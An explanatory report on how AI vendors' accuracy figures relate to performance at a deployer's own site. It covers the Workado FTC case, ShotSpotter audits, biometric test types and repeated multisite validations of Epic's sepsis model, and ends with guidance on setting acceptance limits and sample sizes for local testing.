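# Who checks a vendor AI system's accuracy in the deployer's actual operating conditions

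## What a vendor's accuracy figure measures and who the parties are

An organisation that buys an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually gets an accuracy figure with it. The vendor, the company selling the system, measured it or paid someone to do so, generally before the sale and on data the vendor chose. The buyer becomes the deployer, such as a hospital, police force or shop, and runs the system on its own cases with its own equipment and staff. Errors may be more or less common there than in the vendor's test. Whether anyone counts them depends on contracts, regulation, procurement rules and whether the deployer has people who know how to count them.

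A vendor's claim that its system is 95 per cent accurate is of little use until the buyer knows whose cases the system was tested on, who judged the results, and what threshold was used (the score above which the system raises an alert or declares a match).

A US enforcement action against Workado raised the question of whose cases an accuracy figure is measured on. Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3 per cent accurate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged in its 2025 complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, that the company had neither built the model inside the tool nor tested it on the marketing copy and other plain text that customers submitted. The FTC said two students in Norway had built the model for an undergraduate thesis, to detect machine-written research abstracts,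 and had put it online as open source. On their project page, *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, the students, Sivesind and Winje, reported 98.2 per cent accuracy and labelled the result "in-domain", meaning that the test texts were of the same kind as the training texts. They had also published results for non-academic text, on which, according to the complaint, the best accuracy was 74.5 per cent and the model caught only 53.2 per cent of the AI-written passages.

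### The four-cell table

When the FTC announced the case, it described the 53 per cent as the tool's "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content. The complaint shows that the figure was actually the share of AI-written text that the model caught. The two measures are easy to confuse, and a table of counts is the simplest way to distinguish them.

A hypothetical system reads 1,000 scans, 100 of which show a disease. To score it, a tester compares each output with a reference standard, which is the best available judgement of the right answer, such as a biopsy result or the diagnosis of a panel of specialists.

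| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System raises an alert | 80 (true positives) | 30 (false positives) | 110 |
| System raises no alert | 20 (false negatives) | 870 (true negatives) | 890 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four measures describe the same system on the same day. Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are right: 80 correct alerts plus 870 cases correctly left unflagged, out of 1,000, or 95 per cent. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, 80 out of 100, or 80 per cent. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged, 870 out of 900, or about 97 per cent. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, 80 out of 110, or about 73 per cent.

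Very different systems can also have the same 95 per cent accuracy. One that caught 50 of the 100 diseased patients and raised no false alarms would score 95 per cent, and so would one that caught all 100 and raised 50 false alarms. A system that never raised an alert would score 90 per cent on these scans, and 95 per cent if only 50 of the 1,000 patients had the disease. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians and researchers, gives this as the reason overall accuracy misleads in screening for rare conditions. Positive predictive value has a different weakness because it varies with how common the condition is at each site.

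The table also helps interpret the Workado figures. If the 74.5 and 53.2 per cent came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have correctly classified about 96 per cent of the human texts. It would then have been a bad detector mainly because it missed AI texts, and it would seldom have flagged human writing as AI. A single accuracy figure does not show which kind of error is more common.

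### Threshold, AUC and calibration

Most such systems produce a score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be to trigger a response. A lower threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through the real example of ADNEX, a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The data covered 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. A threshold of 10 per cent put 578 women in the high-risk group, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour and 164 did not. The model missed 20 cancers and correctly cleared 296 women. Those counts give a sensitivity of 95 per cent, a specificity of 64 per cent and an accuracy of 79 per cent, so a vendor could truthfully print either "95 per cent" or "79 per cent"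 in a brochure.

The 10 per cent threshold reflects a medical judgement that up to nine unnecessary advanced operations are acceptable for every woman with cancer who gets the advanced operation she needs. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5 to 40 per cent. A hospital that sets its threshold at 40 per cent can't rely on a sensitivity figure that somebody else measured at the 10 per cent threshold.

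Vendors and researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. ADNEX scored 0.91. But a buyer will run the system at one threshold or a few, and the AUC averages over all of them. Van Calster and colleagues hold that no AUC value is high enough by itself to show that a model is useful.

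The AUC also does not measure calibration, which is the match between the probabilities a system gives and the actual outcomes. Among patients with an estimated risk of 20 per cent, about 20 in 100 should turn out to have the disease. ADNEX had a good AUC but underestimated risk in this group of women, who had 23 per cent more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, because the ranking of patients would stay the same, but no woman would then reach the 10 per cent threshold.

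### Who decides which outputs were right

ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection service, shows how much an accuracy figure can depend on who judges the alerts. Its sensors pick up probable gunfire, and company staff review the sounds before police get an alert. According to ASIS, the association of security professionals, a company spokesperson claimed 97 per cent accuracy across all its police customers. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* found a similar rate of 97.63 per cent for 2022. But the audit relied on clients' reports of errors, so an alert counted as correct if no police force disputed it. The auditors checked whether the rate depended on how readily clients report mistakes, and found that it did not appear to. That is some reassurance, though an officer who finds an empty street may have nothing definite to report.

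New York City's auditors measured accuracy differently, by whether police confirmed a shooting. In the eight months they sampled from 2022 and 2023, between 80 and 92 per cent of alerts went unconfirmed. Smart Cities Dive reported that 13 per cent of the 940 alerts officers answered in June 2023 matched a confirmed shooting. An unconfirmed alert may still be a real gunshot, because a shooting can leave no casings or witnesses. The actual positive predictive value therefore probably lies between the vendor's figure and the auditors' figure, which are far apart.

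In the contract, the police asked the company to detect 90 per cent of outdoor gunfire in the covered areas. This is a sensitivity target, and the company met it most of the time. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* found that this standard did not measure whether alerts led to confirmed shootings. In a shorter summary, the New York City Comptroller (2024) added that the target gave the company a strong incentive to over-report loud noises.

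### Kinds of validation

Researchers call the testing of a model "validation". Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, object that the word suggests a model has passed a test, although many models that have been through a validation study perform poorly.

Internal validation tests a model on the data used to develop it, or on data from the same source. External validation uses data from an organisation that did not supply the development data. Vendor validation is any test that the vendor ran or commissioned, regardless of where the data came from. It may well be a good external study, but buyers often cannot tell. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the public summaries of 691 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared for sale. About 82 per cent of the summaries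 did not give the number of sites, and 53 per cent did not give a sample size. Of the summaries that stated when the data were collected, 83 per cent reported a retrospective test, meaning one that used existing records.

Even a sound external validation measures a model's accuracy only at the hospitals included in it. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that one favourable study cannot establish how well a model will perform elsewhere, because patients and measurement procedures vary between places and change over time. The deployer still lacks a local accuracy test, which measures the system's errors on the deployer's own cases, equipment, settings and workflow. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, call for such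 a test before every deployment and at intervals afterwards. One of their reasons is that staff at different sites act differently on the same output, which no outside dataset can capture.

"Replaced" may be too strong, because a buyer comparing five products can't install all of them, and external studies are the best evidence it will have at that stage. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* instead scales the amount of validation to how widely a tool will be used and how serious its errors would be. For use in one institution, it proposes tests on local records and then a silent trial, in which the system runs on live cases but staff do not see its outputs.

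Monitoring after launch is a separate job that checks for drift, a change in accuracy as cases, equipment or software change. It is harder to do well than a silent trial because staff are acting on the alerts. If a nurse responds to a warning and the patient recovers, the record may look the same as one from a false alarm.

### Technology, scenario and operational tests

Biometrics, the recognition of people by face, voice or fingerprint, has long had a formal vocabulary for these differences. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish it in their joint standard, ISO/IEC 19795. In the current edition of Part 1, ISO (2021) defines three types of test and warns that each needs its own protocol and produces different types of results.

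A technology evaluation runs one or more algorithms on a stored collection of samples. The best-known example is the face recognition vendor test at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to which companies submit their software. ISO (2007) lists the method's strengths in the part of the standard on laboratory testing. Testers can repeat the evaluation exactly, at little cost, on very large populations. They can also compare every person's sample with everyone else's, which is how they estimate very rare false matches. But the method leaves out the encounter between a person and a camera. It covers people turning away or standing in bad light only if the stored images happen to include them, and testers cannot use it to measure how long the whole process takes.

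A scenario evaluation tests the complete system, including its sensor, by having recruited volunteers use it in a mock-up of the intended use. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) used this method because image capture, quality control and the user's experience all affect whether a remote identity check succeeds. The experimenter controls or records the surroundings and generally controls how the volunteers behave. The evaluation does not test the system at the deployer's actual site or with the public there.

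An operational evaluation, the biometric counterpart of the local accuracy test, measures the system in a specific application environment, on the population it is meant for. In a live crowd the tester often doesn't know who everyone is, so missed matches are hard to count unless the tester sends known people through. The ISO (2012) guidance on operational testing also excludes vulnerability testing, so a good result is no evidence of how the system handles people who try to fool it. The result applies only to the site where the test was run.

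Under the standard, testers should also tie each reported number to clear test conditions, according to *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026), a paper on how biometric results are reported. Reporting is looser in practice. Among the representative studies the paper tabulates, face recognition studies report results at false match rates from one in a thousand to one in a million, while voice recognition studies mostly use other measures.

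### The parties

The model developer trains the underlying model. The vendor sells or licenses the system and puts its name to the accuracy figure. "Provider" is a legal role under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, and does not always mean the vendor. Developer and vendor are often the same company, but Workado sold a model that a pair of students had trained, and had not even fine-tuned it. The FTC announced that the order settling the Workado case bars the company from making claims about effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence. The order does not require anyone to test the tool on a particular customer's text.

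An integrator builds a vendor's model into a larger product or service for the deployer, for example by putting a speech recognition model in a hospital's records software. The vendor's figure then describes a component, much as a technology evaluation does. A central purchasing body is a public agency that selects or approves vendors for many deployers. A deployer may take that approval as proof that the system works in places like its own, whether or not the agency tested for that.

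The deployer has the cases, equipment and staff, so it is usually the only party that could test accuracy locally without asking for someone else's data. It may also have the least expertise, and it may have signed a contract in which the vendor disclaims any warranty of accuracy. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a framework for clinicians, advises settling before deployment whether the vendor, the institution or the clinician is accountable when a new tool fails.

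The last party is the person affected, such as a patient, suspect or job applicant. The FTC's complaint mentions a student wrongly accused of cheating and a journalist whose article an editor rejects. These people suffer the consequences of an error, generally have no contract with the vendor, and may never learn that there was an accuracy figure to question.

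## Why accuracy changes at a new site

The best measurements of how accuracy changes between sites come from sepsis alarms, because several hospital groups have tested the same vendor's product on their own patients. Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Prompt treatment saves lives, but in the early hours sepsis can look like many other illnesses. Epic Systems, a major US supplier of hospital record software, offers a model that uses each patient's record to score their risk of sepsis every 15 minutes.

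### The Epic Sepsis Model from 2018 to 2026

Epic built the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it after its release in 2018. Epic's information sheet listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. According to Healthcare Innovation, Karandeep Singh, who chaired the University of Michigan health system's committee on machine learning tools, learned that his hospital had licensed the model but that nobody independent had validated it.

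In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles, Singh and colleagues compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 Michigan hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019. The AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18 per cent) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis (7 per cent of all sepsis cases) whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

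Those results are out of date because Epic released a second version in 2022, a different type of model that customers can retrain on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it locally before switching it on. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites of its own, so this time the vendor's figure was a fair guide to how well the model ranks patients, though a much poorer guide to what any one hospital would experience. The table shows the results with each site's threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

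| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

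### How common the condition is

Bayes' rule shows how much positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. The numerator is the share of all patients who have the condition and trigger an alert. The denominator adds the share who don't have it but trigger an alert.

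In the 2021 Michigan counts, the model caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33 per cent. It wrongly flagged 6,128 of the 35,903 hospitalisations without sepsis, a specificity of 83 per cent. Prevalence was 6.6 per cent, rounded here to 7. The share of alerts that are correct is therefore (0.33 × 0.07) / (0.33 × 0.07 + 0.17 × 0.93) = 0.0231 / 0.1812, or about 13 per cent. Dividing the 843 correct alerts by all 6,971 alerts gives 12 per cent, and the difference comes from rounding the prevalence.

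If the model moved to other hospitals and kept its sensitivity and specificity, 1,000 patients would produce these alerts:

| Prevalence | Correct alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7 | 167 | 4% |
| 7% | 23 | 158 | 13% |
| 20% | 66 | 136 | 33% |

Nurses at the first hospital would check about 26 flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and nurses at the last would check three. On a test set with equal numbers of septic and non-septic patients, 66 per cent of flagged patients would have sepsis, a higher share than any ordinary ward would see.

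The second version of the model was better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without at MetroHealth, a safety net hospital in Cleveland, than at Oregon Health & Science University. It raised false alarms on 4 per cent of patients without sepsis at MetroHealth, compared with 12 per cent in Oregon. Yet a larger share of Oregon's alerts were correct, because sepsis was over three times as common there. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct instead of a fifth.

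Sepsis models are especially prone to false alarms in children's emergency departments, because fewer than 4 in 1,000 visits involve sepsis. PECARN, a US research network for children's emergency care, estimates that even a model with strong predictive performance, set to catch 90 per cent of cases, would flag 58 children for every one who develops sepsis.

### The mix of cases

Sensitivity and specificity, which Bayes' rule takes as fixed, also vary in practice because some patients are harder to classify than others. Researchers from Michigan, Oregon and Washington University compared the first Epic model's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters from 2020 to mid-2022. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer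 patients. The researchers suggest that sepsis is hard to distinguish from a very sick patient's other conditions. If so, a high rate of sepsis raises the share of alerts that are correct, but the model's weaker ability to tell which patients have sepsis offsets some of that gain.

The 2026 results fit that pattern. The two sites made up only of tertiary centres, which take the most complicated patients, had the lowest AUCs. They also had more patients who developed sepsis in hospital, which earlier research suggests is harder to predict than sepsis that begins at home. Four sites are too few to separate these explanations.

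A large number of easy cases can also raise a model's measured accuracy. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of a locally trained copy of the second version at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. The AUC was 0.89 over 198,494 encounters, but 68 per cent of those patients went home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. Much of the overall AUC came from ranking patients who were well enough to go home below those who were not, a task an emergency doctor may need little help with.

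Age has a similar effect. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston. At a threshold of 25, the model caught 35 per cent of sepsis cases among patients under 34 and raised false alarms on fewer than 1 per cent of those without sepsis. Among patients over 69, it caught 67 per cent of cases and raised false alarms on 32 per cent of those without sepsis. With identical software and settings, a hospital in a retirement area would catch a larger share of its sepsis cases than one in a university town, but would also have far more false alarms.

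The largest drop was in a narrow group of very sick children who had received fluids from emergency staff and were being sent to intensive care but had not yet received antibiotics. *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model* reports that a vendor's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.575 in these children, compared with 0.818 for a model the hospital built itself. The comparison favours the hospital's model because its developers trained it on exactly that group.

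Some evidence suggests that good models can cope with a varied population. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* covers the departments of a single hospital. In the emergency department, 95 per cent of the clinical measurements had a statistically significant link with sepsis, compared with only 38 per cent in intensive care. Simple scoring rules performed worse where the measurements they use were less predictive, but the performance of machine learning models varied less. Lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, was the only measurement consistently linked to sepsis in all nine departments.

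### The definition of the outcome

Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed about what counts as sepsis. Singh told Malcom in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had counted a patient as septic if the hospital billed for sepsis, and had dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that hospitals bill differently and that clinicians miss cases. A model built on Epic's definition learns to predict the sepsis that doctors notice, at the time they notice it. Singh's team used a definition closer to those of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Medicare, the US public insurer for older people. The team also removed scores that came after a clinician had stepped in.

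Singh did not accuse Epic of getting its own analysis wrong. The two sides had used different reference standards, so both the site and the definition changed between the two results. This makes the drop from 0.76–0.83 to 0.63 harder to interpret than most retellings suggest. The Michigan result showed that the model was weak at the task the hospital wanted it to do, but not how much accuracy it had lost by moving to Michigan.

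Dutta and colleagues tested one model on the same patients under three definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, and 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality measure. Sepsis-3 is the definition most researchers use, and the hospitals had trained the model on it. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on the definition. The 0.09 spread in AUC equals a good part of the 0.13 to 0.20 gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's, though it comes from a newer model and different hospitals.

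Even a definition of sepsis that everyone accepts may set the onset too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would have started antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. An alert five hours before the official onset therefore looks early in a validation study, but may come two hours after the doctor would have started treatment.

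### The threshold

In a 2021 statement to Jercich, quoted in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic mainly argued that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that "wants to cast a wide net". It said a higher threshold would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It added that hospitals have to tune the model before using it, which the study had not done.

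The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, as Jercich noted. A higher threshold would have reduced the 6,128 false alerts, but it could only have added to the 1,709 missed cases. The choice of threshold cannot explain an AUC of 0.63, because AUC measures performance across all thresholds. Epic had a better point when it described the 183 untreated patients whom the model flagged as people doctors might otherwise have missed. The researchers had presented the same number as a sign of how little the model added to ordinary care.

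Epic later made the opposite complaint about a different study. In a statement to Becker's Hospital Review, it said the researchers had used a threshold several points higher than most customers do, which made the alerts come late. Both complaints may be fair. Epic lets each customer choose the threshold, so a published sensitivity describes only hospitals that use the same threshold as the researchers.

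With the second version, hospitals cannot safely copy a threshold from one another. To catch 60 per cent of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37. Epic recommended 25 to Tufts as a starting point for evaluation. That threshold would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of cases at Michigan and more than 60 per cent at Emory, where it would also have raised more false alarms than a threshold of 37. A hospital can find its own threshold only by running the model on its own patients, often in a silent trial.

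### The moment at which a prediction is scored

The model generates more than 600 scores for a patient who stays in hospital for a week. A tester can count each patient once, checking whether the score ever crossed the threshold before sepsis began, or count every score separately, checking whether sepsis followed within a set number of hours.

In the 2021 Michigan data, staff who responded only to a patient's first alert would have checked about eight patients to find one who developed sepsis at some point in the stay. Healthcare Innovation reported that reassessing patients every time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, would have taken 109 assessments per case.

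Tuttle and colleagues applied both methods to the Tufts patients. The AUC was 0.86 when they counted by patient and 0.62 when they counted by prediction. The number of false alerts for every correct one rose from six to 24. They argue that counting by patient, the usual method, is biased in the model's favour. For a patient with sepsis, the tester picks the highest score in the hours before onset, which requires knowing when onset came, and ignores earlier false alarms. Most patients without sepsis go home within hours, so the model has less time to raise a false alarm about them.

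A nurse who has to respond to the alerts will probably find the second count closer to daily experience. But 0.62 is unusually low. Other teams that scored each prediction separately got 0.84 at Mass General Brigham for sepsis within eight hours, and 0.75 to 0.85 at the four health systems for sepsis within 12 hours. Tuttle and colleagues used the untuned model and calculated a separate result for each hour of the stay before averaging. Their number therefore measures something slightly different from the others, and the gap is not good evidence of a difference between hospitals.

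Measured accuracy also depends on whether the model makes its predictions before or after doctors suspect sepsis. The first Epic model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could reflect treatment that had already begun. Dutta and colleagues checked the second version for a similar problem by removing every prediction made after a doctor had ordered a lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The AUC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. It did not fall when they removed only predictions made after an order for antibiotics or blood cultures. At the other four health systems, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, even when the removed predictions included those made after a lactate order. How much earlier the model identifies sepsis than doctors do seems to depend on how quickly doctors at that hospital order tests.

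### The quality of the inputs

The second Epic model needs a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, to give a dependable score in a patient's first hour. Without one, its scores vary so much that Epic advises hospitals to disregard them. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed that advice and left out patients who became septic in the first hour with no blood count available. This removed 10 per cent of all sepsis cases at Emory and 30 per cent at Michigan.

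The published sensitivity doesn't include those patients. If they count as missed, a threshold that catches 60 per cent of the remaining cases catches only about 42 per cent of all sepsis at Michigan and 54 per cent at Emory. The cause is how fast each hospital can draw and process blood, which depends on staff, patient numbers and access to a laboratory. A hospital might improve the model's usefulness more by speeding up its blood tests than by retraining the model.

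Poor inputs also affect other kinds of AI, such as face recognition, where a test on stored photographs can leave out badly lit faces.

### Staff workflow

Hospitals often mute an alert for some hours after it first appears, so that staff do not see it repeatedly. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this, and in their simulation an eight-hour mute substantially reduced the number of alerts, though it could not make them more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They explain that patients who eventually develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early on, and the mute then hides the later, correct alert. The mute is a local setting that no vendor's accuracy figure reflects, and neither group measured whether it helped or harmed patients.

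Staff can also make a weak alert useful. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers two emergency departments in a large children's health system. When a child's score passed the threshold, a nurse saw an alert and clinicians called a "sepsis huddle", a quick meeting to decide what to do. The researchers evaluated the model on the alerts that actually fired at the threshold in use, and it performed worse than the vendor had reported. They said published figures are hard to carry over because workflows, documentation habits and patient populations differ between sites.

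Children nevertheless received fluids about 17 minutes sooner after the launch. The average time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a change of borderline statistical significance. Deaths within 30 days among children with sepsis fell from 6 to 4 per cent, which could have been chance. The study compared the periods before and after the launch, with no control group, and other things in the hospitals may have changed between 2021 and 2024. Epic defended its own model similarly in 2021, citing a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the model to a 4 per cent reduction in sepsis deaths. A model can be less accurate than advertised and still help patients if its alerts prompt staff to act on something they already half suspected.

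Workflow can distort the accuracy test itself. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as septic only if a clinician has ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may persuade a doctor to order both, and the patient then counts as a correct prediction. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this could have inflated their results. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model went live, which suggests the effect was small.

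### Software changes and drift

At the four health systems, the original model kept running in the background after the second version took over the alerts, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. The original had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84, and 7 to 14 per cent of its alerts were right. The second version did better at every site and at every threshold, but each hospital's earlier test results no longer applied to the model it was using.

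The upgrade also made the old threshold obsolete. Michigan's researchers had tested the first version at a threshold of 6. At Mass General Brigham, the second version, set to a threshold of 9, gave false alarms for 19 per cent of patients without sepsis. A hospital that kept its old setting of 6 after upgrading would probably get more false alarms.

Published evidence goes out of date in the same way. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026), by researchers at Northwell Health in New York, pooled 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports average AUCs of 0.65 for the sepsis model, 0.79 for the best tool, which predicts whether a patient will deteriorate, and 0.62 for the worst, which predicts missed appointments.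 It also reports that the averages were consistently below Epic's own figures, and that those for the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life tools were below Epic's stated uncertainty ranges.

Epic replied that most of the studies concerned first-generation models and pointed to the better results from the four health systems. That is a reasonable objection to judging the current product by the 0.65 figure, but it is less reassuring for customers who had not upgraded. By Epic's count, in August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

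Accuracy can also drift as patients and clinical habits change, even if the software stays the same. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC each week from March to August 2024, with the model's version and settings frozen, and found no drift. But that period covered only five and a half months, and clinicians could not see the scores. Once clinicians see the scores, their response to the alerts becomes another source of drift, and Wong, Currey and colleagues write that researchers have no standard way to correct for it.

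### A model that travelled well

Accuracy does not always fall at a new site. Duke University's health system in North Carolina developed the Sepsis Watch model. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on records from Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The data covered 205,005 encounters in 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments, two attached to hospitals and two freestanding. The AUC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at all four.

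They also reported areas under the precision-recall curve from 0.177 to 0.252. This measure is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all levels of sensitivity, so even with excellent ranking, most alerts would be false at most settings, as Bayes' rule predicts for a rare condition.

Several things may have helped Sepsis Watch. All the patients were in emergency departments, where Epic's second version also did best. At Mass General Brigham, that version's AUC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments and 0.76 in intensive care. The Sepsis Watch test used past records, so it did not measure how Summa's staff would respond to live alerts. Some of the researchers also had a commercial interest. *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* (2024), an earlier version of the study, discloses that several of them had written software licensed to Cohere Med, whose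 own staff were among the co-authors. The result is still good evidence that a model from a university hospital can rank emergency patients well in community hospitals several hundred miles away.

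## How a deployer can test a system on its own cases

Researchers learned how the sepsis models performed by running them on each hospital's own patients, and many deployers could do the same with the systems they buy. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the effort goes into deciding which errors matter, finding enough true cases and hiding the system's output from the people who judge the cases.

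### The use and the acceptance limits

A tester should begin by writing down what staff will do with each output, because that determines which error does the most harm. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin imaging, describes PROVE-AI, a study of an algorithm for spotting melanoma. The researchers fixed a threshold in advance that was meant to catch 95 per cent of melanomas. Among 603 lesions, the algorithm caught 92 of the 95 melanomas but raised about 318 false alarms, a specificity of only 37.4 per cent. If every alarm led to a biopsy, doctors would biopsy more than three other lesions for each melanoma they found, whereas a dermatologist who treated the score as one clue among several might spend a few seconds considering each false alarm.

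The deployer then sets acceptance limits before seeing any results. A hospital that has already seen a result of 71 per cent can easily convince itself that 70 per cent is enough. *Self-Powered IIoT Steam-Trap Condition Monitoring*, an engineering paper about the valves that drain water from steam pipes, likewise recommends that factory engineers should set acceptance thresholds and sample sizes before they collect data, and should base them on what the site requires.

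The limit should apply to the whole confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. If a hospital needs a sensitivity of at least 75 per cent, a result of 78 per cent with an interval from 70 to 86 does not show that the system meets the limit, because the true sensitivity could be below 75 per cent.

### How many cases the test needs

A tester who measures a proportion p on n cases gets a result with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95 per cent of such results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. Setting that distance equal to the margin the tester wants, d, and solving for n gives:

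n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

The tester has to guess p in advance. If the guess is a sensitivity of about 80 per cent, estimating it to within 5 points requires a sample of 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05², or about 246. Sensitivity is measured only on patients who have the disease, so the hospital needs 246 of them. If 7 per cent of its patients have the disease, it has to test about 3,500 patients.

| Margin on a sensitivity of 80% | True cases needed | Patients needed at 2% prevalence | At 7% | At 20% |
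|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points either way | 62 | 3,100 | 890 | 310 |
| 5 points | 246 | 12,300 | 3,500 | 1,230 |
| 3 points | 683 | 34,200 | 9,800 | 3,400 |

When a condition is rare, measuring specificity takes far fewer patients than measuring sensitivity. The same 3,500 patients include over 3,200 without the disease, enough to measure a specificity of 83 per cent to within about 1.3 percentage points. If a subgroup makes up a tenth of the hospital's patients, the hospital needs ten times as many patients overall to get the same precision for that subgroup.

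The right sample size also depends on which measure the deployer will base its decision on. Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, checked two models at Stanford that pick out patients for conversations about end-of-life care. They chose their minimum sample sizes to measure calibration. For cancer inpatients, 70 per cent of whom they expected to be at high risk, the minimum was only 19 patients. That is enough to tell whether the model's total predicted risk is roughly right, but it would include only about 13 true cases. A sensitivity of 80 per cent measured on 13 cases has a margin of error of 22 percentage points either way.

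In a small sample the tester may find no errors at all. The formula then gives a margin of zero, which is plainly wrong. If the true error rate is q, the chance of n independent cases without a single error is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest error rate that leaves at least a 5 per cent chance of such a clean run is:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a test of n cases finds no errors, the exact upper bound on the error rate is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 100 cases, the exact bound is 2.95 per cent and the approximation is 3 per cent. For 20 cases, they are 13.9 and 15 per cent.

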